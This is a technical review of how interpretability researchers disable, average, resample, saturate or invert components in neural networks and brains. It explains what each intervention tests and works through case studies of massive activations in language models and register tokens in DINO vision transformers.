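# Disabling versus inverting internal components as evidence of their function

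## Five ways to replace a component's activity and what each one tests

Experimenters use ablation, inactivation and stimulation to find out what a part of a neural network or a brain does. They change the part's activity and measure how the behaviour of the whole system changes. Neuroscientists have done this since the 1820s, when Jean Pierre Flourens and others began removing tissue from animals' brains. The same approach is the main tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations a trained artificial network carries out. Recordings can show that a brain region is active while an animal performs a task, but Bell and Bultitude (2018) argue in *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, that a causal claim requires interfering with the region.

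An experimenter can silence a component, hold its activity at the average, substitute its activity from another occasion, drive it to an extreme, or reverse its sign. The choice matters because the same component can look indispensable under one change and irrelevant under another. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) names three decisions that affect the outcome (the replacement value, the score and the reference set of inputs) and notes that researchers often leave them unstated.

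Here, a component is any internal part that an experimenter can change separately. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

### What an experimenter can change

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector at each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, write the update in one layer as two additions:

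r̃ = r + Attn(LN(r))

r_next = r̃ + MLP(LN(r̃))

Here r is the stream as it enters the layer, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales it. Attn is the layer's attention part, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part that works on each position separately.

The attention part consists of attention heads, each of which computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, copies information from the relevant positions and adds the result to the residual stream. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a simple example, the induction head, across 34 transformers. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. In small models, disabling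 these heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text.

The MLP part consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a number called a logit for each possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens. Experimenters often score an intervention by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

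Some researchers change sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of heads or neurons. An SAE is a separately trained network that approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, plus a constant vector b: h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ..., where each d is a direction and each f is its strength. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero on any one input.

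Experimenters have much coarser control in a brain. A permanent lesion destroys tissue, by suction or with a toxin. Inactivation silences tissue reversibly. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, compare inactivation methods by speed. Drugs act within minutes, and their effects can last for days. Cooling takes several minutes to work. Chemogenetics, in which a drug acts on receptors introduced into chosen cells, works over minutes to hours. Optogenetics uses light instead of a drug and can switch cells within milliseconds. Stimulation raises activity, through an electrode or light-sensitive proteins that make neurons fire.

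None of these methods sets a firing rate to an exact number. Silencing is often indirect. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* explains that optogenetic inactivation of cortex usually means strongly exciting the inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. Slonina and colleagues add that a silenced area may keep some residual activity, which other areas may still process as valid input. The border of the silenced area is also uncertain. If the drug or the cold spreads too far, the experimenter overestimates the target's role. If it misses part of the target, the spared tissue may support the behaviour and hide that role.

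### The five replacements

Let a be a component's normal activation on the current input x, m its average activation over a stated set of inputs, and a' the value the experimenter replaces a with.

Zeroing sets a' = 0, which tests what happens when the component contributes nothing. It is the simplest of the five because it needs no reference data. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a network and may not be a neutral or resting state. The later layers developed during training alongside the component's usual output, including any constant part.

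Mean replacement sets a' = m, the component's mean activation, and tests whether the component's variation across inputs matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) splits a head's activation into two terms, a = m + δ(x), where δ(x) is the deviation on input x. Zeroing removes both terms, while mean replacement removes only δ(x). The result depends on which inputs are averaged. A mean over prompts with the same template as the test prompt preserves what those prompts have in common, but a mean over all English text does not.

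That dependence causes problems in practice. Park and colleagues studied mathematical reasoning, where prompts differ widely in length and content. In a pilot, they replaced the activity of two sets of five heads with its mean. One set had emerged during reasoning training and the other came from the base model. Replacing either set lowered the score on a competition benchmark from about 60 to about 50. They took this as a sign that mean replacement distinguished poorly between the sets, so they switched to zeroing, and they treat those results only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. The similar drops could also simply mean that the two sets matter equally.

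Resampling sets a' = a(x'), the component's activation on some other input x'. It tests whether the component carries information that distinguishes x from x'. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of x' determines what the experiment tests. In their example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals which components deal with the landmark. Inserting activations from the same sentence in Italian reveals which ones register the language, and may not affect recall of the fact. Zeroing disrupts a component whichever of these purposes it serves, so it cannot separate them. When x' is drawn at random, a single run is weak evidence, and the experimenter has to average over many. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that averaging the effects of many different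 activations differs from inserting the average activation, as mean replacement does.

Saturation sets a' = A, where A lies at or beyond the top of the component's normal range. It tests what the component can cause when it is as active as possible, even if the input would not normally activate it that strongly.

Negation sets a' = −a, reversing every entry if a is a vector. It tests whether opposite activity produces opposite behaviour. Two other operations are also called inversion. Reflection about the mean sets a' = 2m − a, which reverses only the deviation from the mean, so an activation 3 above average becomes one 3 below. Negative clamping sets a' = −c for a chosen positive c, regardless of the component's original activation. It therefore introduces a signal even when the component is inactive, whereas negation leaves an inactive component at 0. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen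 direction v to the model's activation vector, h' = h + cv, without removing the original activation.

Experimenters can apply the same operations to a single direction in a vector. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's representation and then checks whether predictions get worse. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method, a simple classifier first finds the direction w that encodes the property, and the experimenter then projects the activation h onto the space at right angles to w. If w has length 1, the result is h' = h − (w·h)w, which zeroes the activation along w. Doubling the subtracted term gives h' = h − 2(w·h)w, which negates the activation along w.

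### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if its activity can produce the behaviour. Zeroing, mean replacement and resampling mostly test necessity. Saturation tests sufficiency, and so does resampling when the experimenter runs it in the opposite direction.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising. Both use a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore it. The two can give different results. If a component C gives the right answer only when A and B both have their clean values, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore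 it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two to be clean, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone does not break it because the other is still clean. In this second case, an experimenter who used only noising would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

Denoising a component can restore a behaviour even if the component depends on others that were not restored. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the prediction, because its clean activation already includes the result of the head's work. Denoising therefore shows only that the signal at that point in the path is sufficient. A stricter test disables everything except the proposed mechanism. *Retrieval and competition*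 (2026) does this in a model of protein sequences, zeroing all components outside a small circuit and checking whether the circuit still reproduces the behaviour. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applies the same idea to directions, keeping only those that encode a property. It also warns that a model may use a property even if performance survives the property's removal.

Neuroscientists draw the same distinction. *Connectomes* describes a simulation of the whole fly brain in which researchers silence neurons to test necessity and activate them to test sufficiency, then check the predictions in living flies. Researchers hoped that lesions and activation together would identify the necessary and sufficient regions for each task, but different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, a property called degeneracy. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain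 Region*, this led many researchers to accept that a behaviour may have no necessary and sufficient area. Slonina and colleagues give an example from hearing. Researchers had attributed large deficits in sound localisation to the loss of primary auditory cortex, but one group found deficits of that size only when they cooled that area and a neighbouring one together, not when they cooled either alone.

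If a behaviour survives the loss of a region, the rest of the system is sufficient for it, but the lost region may still normally take part. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* cites a version of this argument by Grobstein, who held that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but not necessary to it. In language models, later components can make up for a disabled one within a single computation, which researchers call self-repair. If disabling a region does impair the behaviour, the result is still ambiguous. The region may be necessary because it supplies the information that shapes the behaviour (an instructive role) or only because other regions need its activity to function (a permissive role).

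Some null results occur because the model already fails the task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, on a copying task and an arithmetic task. The model scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on arithmetic, so no intervention could have lowered its arithmetic score. On copying, measured with a continuous score, the five heads that looked most important in one half of the data also had a larger effect in the other half than nearly all of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of heads. Without a comparison to random heads, a drop after zeroing may show only that removing any head harms performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets four conditions for accepting a proposed circuit: restoring it brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler substitute preserves the behaviour,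 and these results hold on new examples.

### The linear case

How much does inversion add to an experiment that has already disabled the component? Suppose first that the downstream score y depends on the activation along a straight line, y = c + ba, where b is the slope. Several of the interventions belong to one family:

a' = m + k(a − m)

With k = 1 nothing changes. With k = 0 the formula gives mean replacement, with k = −1 reflection about the mean, and with k above 1 amplification of the deviation. The effect on the score is

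y' − y = b(a' − a) = (k − 1) · b · (a − m)

Mean replacement therefore changes the score by −b(a − m) and reflection by −2b(a − m), exactly twice as much. If mean replacement lowers a logit difference by 3, reflection will lower it by 6, and doubling the deviation (k = 2) will raise it by 3. Similarly, scaling around zero (a' = ka) changes the score by (k − 1)ba, so zeroing changes it by −ba and negation by −2ba. For vector activations, b becomes a vector of slopes and the products become dot products, but the factor of two remains.

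In a linear system, a researcher who has measured the effect of mean replacement can therefore calculate the effect of reflection without running the experiment. The larger effect of reflection may be easier to distinguish from measurement noise, but it is not evidence that the component plays a larger role.

Resampling changes the score by b(a(x') − a) on a single draw and by −b(a − m) on average over many draws, the same as mean replacement. Individual draws scatter around that average, which matters if the experimenter squares the changes before averaging them. If σ² is the variance of the activation, the mean squared change is b²σ² for mean replacement, 2b²σ² for resampling and 4b²σ² for reflection. For zeroing it is b²(σ² + m²), which can be very large for a component whose activation has a large mean but varies little.

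New information appears once the response bends. Let f be the curve that relates activation to score, and write d for the deviation a − m. Call the change under mean replacement M and the change under reflection R. Then

R − 2M = f(m + d) + f(m − d) − 2f(m)

The right-hand side is zero when f is a straight line. For a curve, it measures how far the average of f at the two mirror-image points lies from f at the midpoint. Reflection adds this information to what mean replacement shows, but the extra term can also hide a component's effect. If later components respond only to the size of the deviation, as in f(a) = (a − m)², reflection changes nothing, while mean replacement removes the whole signal. An experimenter who used only reflection would wrongly conclude that the component is irrelevant.

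How straight the line is depends partly on which layer the component is in. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the logit difference is a mostly linear function of the final residual stream, apart from the normalisation step. The factor of two should therefore hold fairly well for a head in the last layer. An early component acts through many nonlinear layers, so for it the factor of two is only a baseline for comparison. The choice of score can also introduce nonlinearity. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so a researcher who measures probabilities may find a nonlinearity that comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities.

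### A worked example

For example, a component might output an activation a = 10 + s, where s is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. The 10 is a constant baseline, and s carries the information. The downstream score is 2(a − 10) when a is above 5. At 5 or below, the rest of the system breaks down and the score is −20. On an input with s = +1, the activation is 11 and the normal score is 2.

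| Intervention | Inserted value | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Zeroing | 0 | −20 | −22 |
| Mean replacement | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Resampling | 11 or 9 | 2 or −2 | 0 or −4 |
| Reflection about the mean | 9 | −2 | −4 |
| Negation | −11 | −20 | −22 |
| Saturation at 30 | 30 | 40 | +38 |

Someone who only zeroed the component would call it critical. This is true of the constant 10, but the result doesn't depend on s, since an input with s = −1 also ends at −20. Negation adds no information because it also gives −20. Both values lie far below the threshold, so the factor of two between zeroing and negation disappears. Someone who only used mean replacement would conclude that the component carries a modest amount of information and would miss the collapse. The score of 40 under saturation shows that the component can drive the score far beyond its normal limits of 2 and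 −2.

Reflection has exactly twice the effect of mean replacement here, as the linear formula requires, because 9, 10 and 11 all lie on the straight part of the curve. But if the sign of the score decides between two answers, the two interventions lead to different behaviour, because the choice is a step function of the score and therefore nonlinear. Mean replacement brings the score to 0, which selects neither answer, while reflection brings it to −2, which selects the opposite answer.

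Each mean squared change is an average over both kinds of input. Mean replacement moves the score from 2 or −2 to 0, so the squared change is always 4. Resampling leaves the score unchanged half the time and moves it by 4 the other half, which gives (0 + 16)/2 = 8. Reflection always moves it by 4, which gives 16. Zeroing moves it by 22 or 18, which gives (484 + 324)/2 = 404.

Guo and colleagues use a similar scale on real models. They divide the mean squared change by twice the variance of the normal score, which is 2 × 4 = 8 in the example. Resampling then scores 1, which is the highest possible value in the ideal case and indicates that the component carries all of the variation. Guo and colleagues treat values above 1 as a warning that an intervention has pushed the model into an abnormal state. This warning works for resampling and, in the example, for zeroing, which scores 50.5. But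 reflection scores 2 without producing any abnormal value, so the limit of 1 should not be applied to inversion.

Guo and colleagues' main experiment compares swapping a component's output with zeroing it. GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP's output at the last token with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the right answer fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Across 500 pairs of prompts that asked for facts, swapping this MLP's output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. The MLP ranked first in importance among 24 parts of the model by their measure, but between 9th and 13th by three standard methods, including zeroing.

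For a linear response and independently drawn replacements, resampling has 2σ²/(σ² + m²) times the effect of zeroing, or exactly 2 times when the average, m, is zero. So if a component's average contribution to the score is small, giving it the wrong content can have twice the effect of removing it, without any special mechanism. This could account for most of the 2.31 ratio. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the MLP carries content. Guo and colleagues varied what the two prompts had in common. When both asked for the same relation, such as citizenship, the effect of swapping fell from 0.214 to 0.081 on their scale. When both concerned the same subject, it fell only to 0.172.

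### Values that the system never produces

The collapse to −20 in the example happens at activations that no input produces. Activations unlike any that normal inputs produce are called off-distribution, and results obtained with them are hard to interpret because training never shaped the network's response to them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with information from other components and puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage.

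Zeroing is the replacement most often suspected of being off-distribution, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, labels it off-distribution by construction. Mean replacement can have the same problem. In the worked example, the mean is 10, a value the component never takes, and using it does no harm only because the response is a straight line between 9 and 11. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about a model's internals, points out that an average need not lie among the plausible activations, and that training does not constrain the model's output when it doesn't. That output may happen to be too high or too low. If it is too high, mean replacement appears to harm a model that already guesses too high and to help one that guesses too low.

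The same appendix gives a hypothetical case in which zeroing a component hides its role. A model is trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes components during training. The model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but when M2 is at zero it switches to M3 and does almost as well, so zeroing makes M2 look useless. Mean replacement does the same if M2's average is zero. Resampling gives M2 a plausible but wrong value, so the model doesn't switch to M3 and performance falls.

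Resampling gives a component a value that it really takes on some input, but the combination with the other components' values can be new. If one head's activity indicates a French sentence while every other component's indicates an English one, the model is in an off-distribution state even though each value is ordinary on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer closely matched prompts partly because fewer components' values then conflict with the inserted one.

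Before inverting a component, researchers need to check whether it can be negative. The entries of an attention head's output are weighted sums that can take either sign, and the position of the residual stream along most directions can too. Reversing the sign of these quantities may therefore produce an ordinary value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, relied on this in BERT, a language model that fills in masked words. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater" because the verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love". The researchers trained classifiers to find eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them, then flipped the sign of the masked verb's representation along these directions so that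 it encoded the verb as inside the clause.

If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, the flip should cause one specific mistake, agreement with "officers". The flip did cause this mistake, raising the probability of error by 14 percentage points in the seventh of BERT's twelve layers, and flips along random directions produced no such pattern. Removing the information could have shown that BERT needs it, but a prediction of which error will follow is less likely to come true by accident. Ravfogel and colleagues reversed the sign and also multiplied the flipped part by 4 (k = −4 in the formula for scaling around zero), so a linear response would change by 5ba, compared with 2ba for negation alone. They report similar trends for other multipliers.

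Other components normally have no negative activity, or almost none. A ReLU neuron, one of the most common types, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. (Smoother variants, including the one in GPT-2, dip very slightly below zero.) SAE features have strengths of zero or more, and a neuron in a brain cannot fire fewer than zero spikes per second. Negating an active ReLU neuron or SAE feature therefore creates a state that never occurs in normal operation. The residual stream then receives a push of the usual size in the opposite direction. This would again have twice the effect of zeroing in a linear system, but the later layers of a real network may respond to the reversed push as they would to something else, perhaps something that another feature represents. The change in behaviour then shows what the reversed direction does, which may differ from what the feature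 does.

Reflection about the mean has the same problem as negation when an activation is more than twice its mean, because the result is negative. This is nearly always the case when a sparse feature is active. For example, a feature that has strength 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1. When it is active, zeroing gives 0 and mean replacement gives 0.1, which is practically the same, while reflection gives −9.8 and negation gives −10. On the other 99% of inputs, zeroing and negation change nothing, and reflection inserts a negligible 0.2. Clamping the feature to −10 inserts a strong, unfamiliar signal on every input, including those where the feature played no part in the computation.

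A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so an experimenter cannot reduce its activity below silence. If a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second on average, an experimenter could in principle reflect its activity about that average, turning 30 into 10 and 10 into 30, but this would require controlling individual cells from moment to moment. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes even the more modest aim of driving a population in patterns consistent with its natural activity as an emerging challenge. Most stimulation is cruder. *Spatiotemporally precise optogenetic activation of sensory neurons in freely walking Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies, cautions that brief pulses of light are unlikely to mimic the natural activity of the neurons they excite, so such experiments are closer to saturation than to resampling.

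## Massive activations and register tokens: ruinous to zero, harmless to average

The invented component in the worked example above had a constant baseline of 10 and a small signal on top. Real language models contain something very similar. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of entries in the residual stream, which they called massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest and barely vary between texts. In the models they tested, zeroing these entries destroyed performance, while replacing them with their means had almost no effect.

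### Four numbers in LLaMA2-7B

Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. When Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, the residual stream after each layer contains about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of about 0.2. At most four of them are massive. These occur only in two fixed entries of each token's vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30.

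Over 100 text sequences, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. An activation of median size varied much more relative to its average, which was 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to fixed values in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run normally. They scored the models by accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks and by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 5.47 equally likely tokens. The perplexities below are for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

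| Replacement | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zeroing | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean replacement | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The zeroed models did no better than random guessing, which would average about 40% because three of the benchmarks have two answer choices and the other two mostly have four.

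As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. This control is weak because zeroing an activation of 0.2 moves it by only 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation moves it by more than 2,500. Mean replacement is a better control. It typically moves the largest activation by about 141, hundreds of times the size of a median activation, and perplexity stays the same.

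The mean m of the largest activation is about 18 times its typical deviation from m. Setting the activation to m removes only the deviation and does no harm, so the damage from zeroing must come from the loss of m. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases, constants the model adds regardless of the input, like b in y = Wx + b.

The two kinds of inversion should differ just as sharply. Reflection about the mean would turn an activation of 2,698 into 2,416, still an ordinary value for it. Negation would turn it into −2,698, twice as far from its normal value as zero is.

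The result depends heavily on which positions are averaged. Sun and colleagues averaged over the positions where massive activations occur. If they had averaged the same entry over all 4,096 tokens of a long text, the mean would have been only about 1, because just two of the values are massive. Replacing the massive values with that mean would have been almost the same as zeroing them, and presumably just as ruinous.

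### How the model uses the constant

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's normalised residual stream. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key gives an attention logit. The softmax function turns these logits into shares that add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

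From layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, the attention logits between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while those for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest gap between them makes a large difference to attention. If one token has a logit of 1 and 50 others have logits of −5, the first receives 89% of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

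Sun and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output from that of all other tokens. The sink tokens' contribution was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts, so the heads in effect add a constant. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing to copy, and placing them on sink tokens is then harmless. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) cites later studies that describe heads dominated by sinks as dormant and the sink tokens as dumping grounds.

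Normalisation helps explain why small changes in a massive activation are harmless. LLaMA2 divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. If a vector has 4,096 entries and the largest by far are 2,557 and −1,507, its root mean square is about 46. After division, the two massive entries become about 55 and −32, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. If the larger one rises by a standard deviation, the pair becomes about 56 and −31, so the head receives practically the same vector. Zeroing both makes the divisor much smaller, so the token's ordinary entries become many times larger after division. The sink then resembles an ordinary word, and attention that went to a constant goes to real content instead.

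If a model needs massive activations only to build this constant, supplying the constant directly should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

### What later work revised

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the intervention on a much wider range of models. They also began each text with the special start marker that most models see in training, which Sun and colleagues had left out by default. These are some of their WikiText perplexities:

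| Model | Intact | Zeroing | Mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Mean replacement is harmless in every row, but zeroing ranges from catastrophic to harmless. OPT-6.7B has massive activations, yet zeroing them is harmless. Zeroing shows whether a model depends on the constant, so it distinguishes OPT-6.7B from LLaMA-2-7B where mean replacement alone could not. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models depend on the constant. Zeroing tends to do more damage in models whose massive activations rise quickly in the first layers and then stay level, but there are exceptions.

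A model that assigned equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 256,000. The zeroed Gemma-7B had a perplexity about 10¹⁹ times higher, so it must have given the correct tokens almost no probability. Lost information alone would not make its predictions so much worse than uniform guessing. This looks like what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the inserted value gives the later layers misleading information.

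Owen and colleagues also questioned the remedy of adding extra keys and values. In GPT-2, this shrank the massive activations, but the model scored lower on a test of commonsense reasoning. In a LLaMA model with one billion parameters, it did not shrink them, and the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. When the researchers replaced the normalisation layers with a squashing function, the largest activation fell to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. The explanation based on normalisation is therefore incomplete, although a squashing function also compresses extreme values and may have some of the same effects as normalisation.

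Other results separate large activations from attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared small models trained with and without various design changes. Adding a gate to the attention mechanism cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 without a matching fall in attention to the sink. Another change cut it from 97.9 to 38.9, while the sink's share of attention rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

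*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to a single entry, or channel, that controls whether they form. In the model tested, the channel's normal value is 8.81, and the first token receives 89% of the attention in the next layer. This share hardly changed when the researchers fixed the channel at any value from −2.5 upwards. At −7.5 and below, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 46%. An experimenter who only set the channel to zero would therefore have seen little change and concluded that it does nothing. The remaining 46% suggests that massive activations are not the only reason the first token attracts attention.

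Massive activations can also distort experiments on other components. Researchers often rank SAE features by zeroing each one and measuring how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random starting points and checked whether the same features ranked highest. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

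This happens because massive activations, though nearly constant from text to text, differ enormously between tokens. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the residual stream lies along a single direction, v, which mostly separates the tokens with massive activations from the rest. An SAE can reconstruct this huge component in many ways. Suppose the component is 1,000 units along v. One feature pointing along v with strength 1,000 would reproduce it. So would two features of strength 1,000 that point 60 degrees away from v on opposite sides. Each contributes 500 along v and 866 perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel. If an experimenter zeroes one of the pair, half of the component along v disappears and an error of 866 appears perpendicular to v.

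Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top-ranked feature. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, so most of the features' apparent importance came from breaking the cancellation. When they removed v before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

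Mean replacement did not solve this problem. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top features recurred under zeroing and 4.0% under mean replacement. The choice of average is again the likely reason, since a sparse feature's overall mean is close to zero. Resampling from all tokens had the same weakness and the same 4.0% result. When Delisle and Tan replaced only active values, using other active values of the same feature, 83% recurred. This worked less well elsewhere, with only 27.5% recurring in the research model Pythia-1.4B.

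### Register tokens in DINO vision models

Large activations also appear in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. These models usually add a class token, written CLS, which gathers information about the whole image. In large models, a few patch tokens, typically in plain background areas, often develop abnormally large activations. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that earlier researchers interpreted these tokens as a global memory, and so gave the models extra tokens, called registers, so that image patches would not be used for this memory.

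In 2024, Sun and colleagues had already proposed a different interpretation, that registers act as learned constants. In DINOv2, a family of vision models trained without labels, they replaced every register's activation at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. This should erase any information the registers store about the current image, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in all four model sizes.

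Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, compared this result with the effect of zeroing. They tested DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers and the newer DINOv3, which also has four, each at about 21 million and about 86 million parameters. They intervened after every layer and kept the models' weights fixed.

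The experiments covered four tasks. In classification, a linear classifier sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In retrieval, the model had to find another version of the same photograph. In correspondence, it had to match patches that show the same point in two images, and in segmentation, it had to label each patch by the object it belongs to.

Besides zeroing the registers, Parodi and colleagues tried three other replacements. One was the average activation for each layer, taken over 5,000 images. Another was random noise with the same mean and variance as the real activations. The last was shuffling, a form of resampling in which each image receives the registers of other images, drawn separately at every layer. These are the results for the smaller DINOv3:

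| Registers | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Zeroing | 25.4% | 57.8% | 47.6% |
| Mean replacement | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Matched noise | 62.0% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Shuffling | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The other models with registers showed the same pattern. In the smaller DINOv2 with registers, zeroing lowered classification accuracy from 67.3% to 48.4%, while the other replacements left it between 67.0% and 67.8%. In the larger DINOv3, zeroing lowered it from 73.3% to 36.8%, while all three other replacements gave 73.4%. Zeroing four randomly chosen patch tokens lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point in the smaller models, so the damage isn't explained by the loss of just any four tokens.

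Attention patterns suggest why zeroing is so destructive. In the last layer of the smaller DINOv3, the CLS token directs 29.1% of its attention to the registers. Parodi and colleagues measured how much each intervention changed the model's attention, with 0 meaning no change. In the last layer, zeroing scored 0.177 and mean replacement scored 0.001. The disturbance grew from layer to layer, which is consistent with later layers reacting to an input they never received in training.

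The other replacements may have been harmless in DINOv3 only because they barely changed the patch features. Parodi and colleagues compared these features before and after each intervention using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the smaller DINOv2 with registers, the three replacements gave values of 0.952 to 0.959, so they did alter the features, and performance still held up. In DINOv3, the values were 0.998 to 0.999. The DINOv3 result may therefore mean that the registers pass on little image-specific information, rather than that later layers receive such information and ignore it.

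Mean replacement of the CLS token, by contrast, lowers classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes and exactly what zeroing gives. The token's content clearly matters for this task, but the result was close to inevitable, because the classifier receives its input from CLS. After mean replacement, that input is the same vector for every photograph, so the classifier has to give the same answer each time. The harmlessness of mean replacement for registers is more informative, because registers affect the classifier only through other tokens.

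These experiments show that DINO models need something in the register positions that resembles a normal register. They don't show how wide the range of acceptable values is, because all three successful replacements preserve the registers' usual average. They also don't show that the models never use what registers contain. Parodi and colleagues could identify an image's class from single registers, so registers hold some image-specific information. They tested only fixed models on standard tasks, so the content may still matter after fine-tuning (further training on a new task), when the model must adapt from only a few examples, or in image generation.

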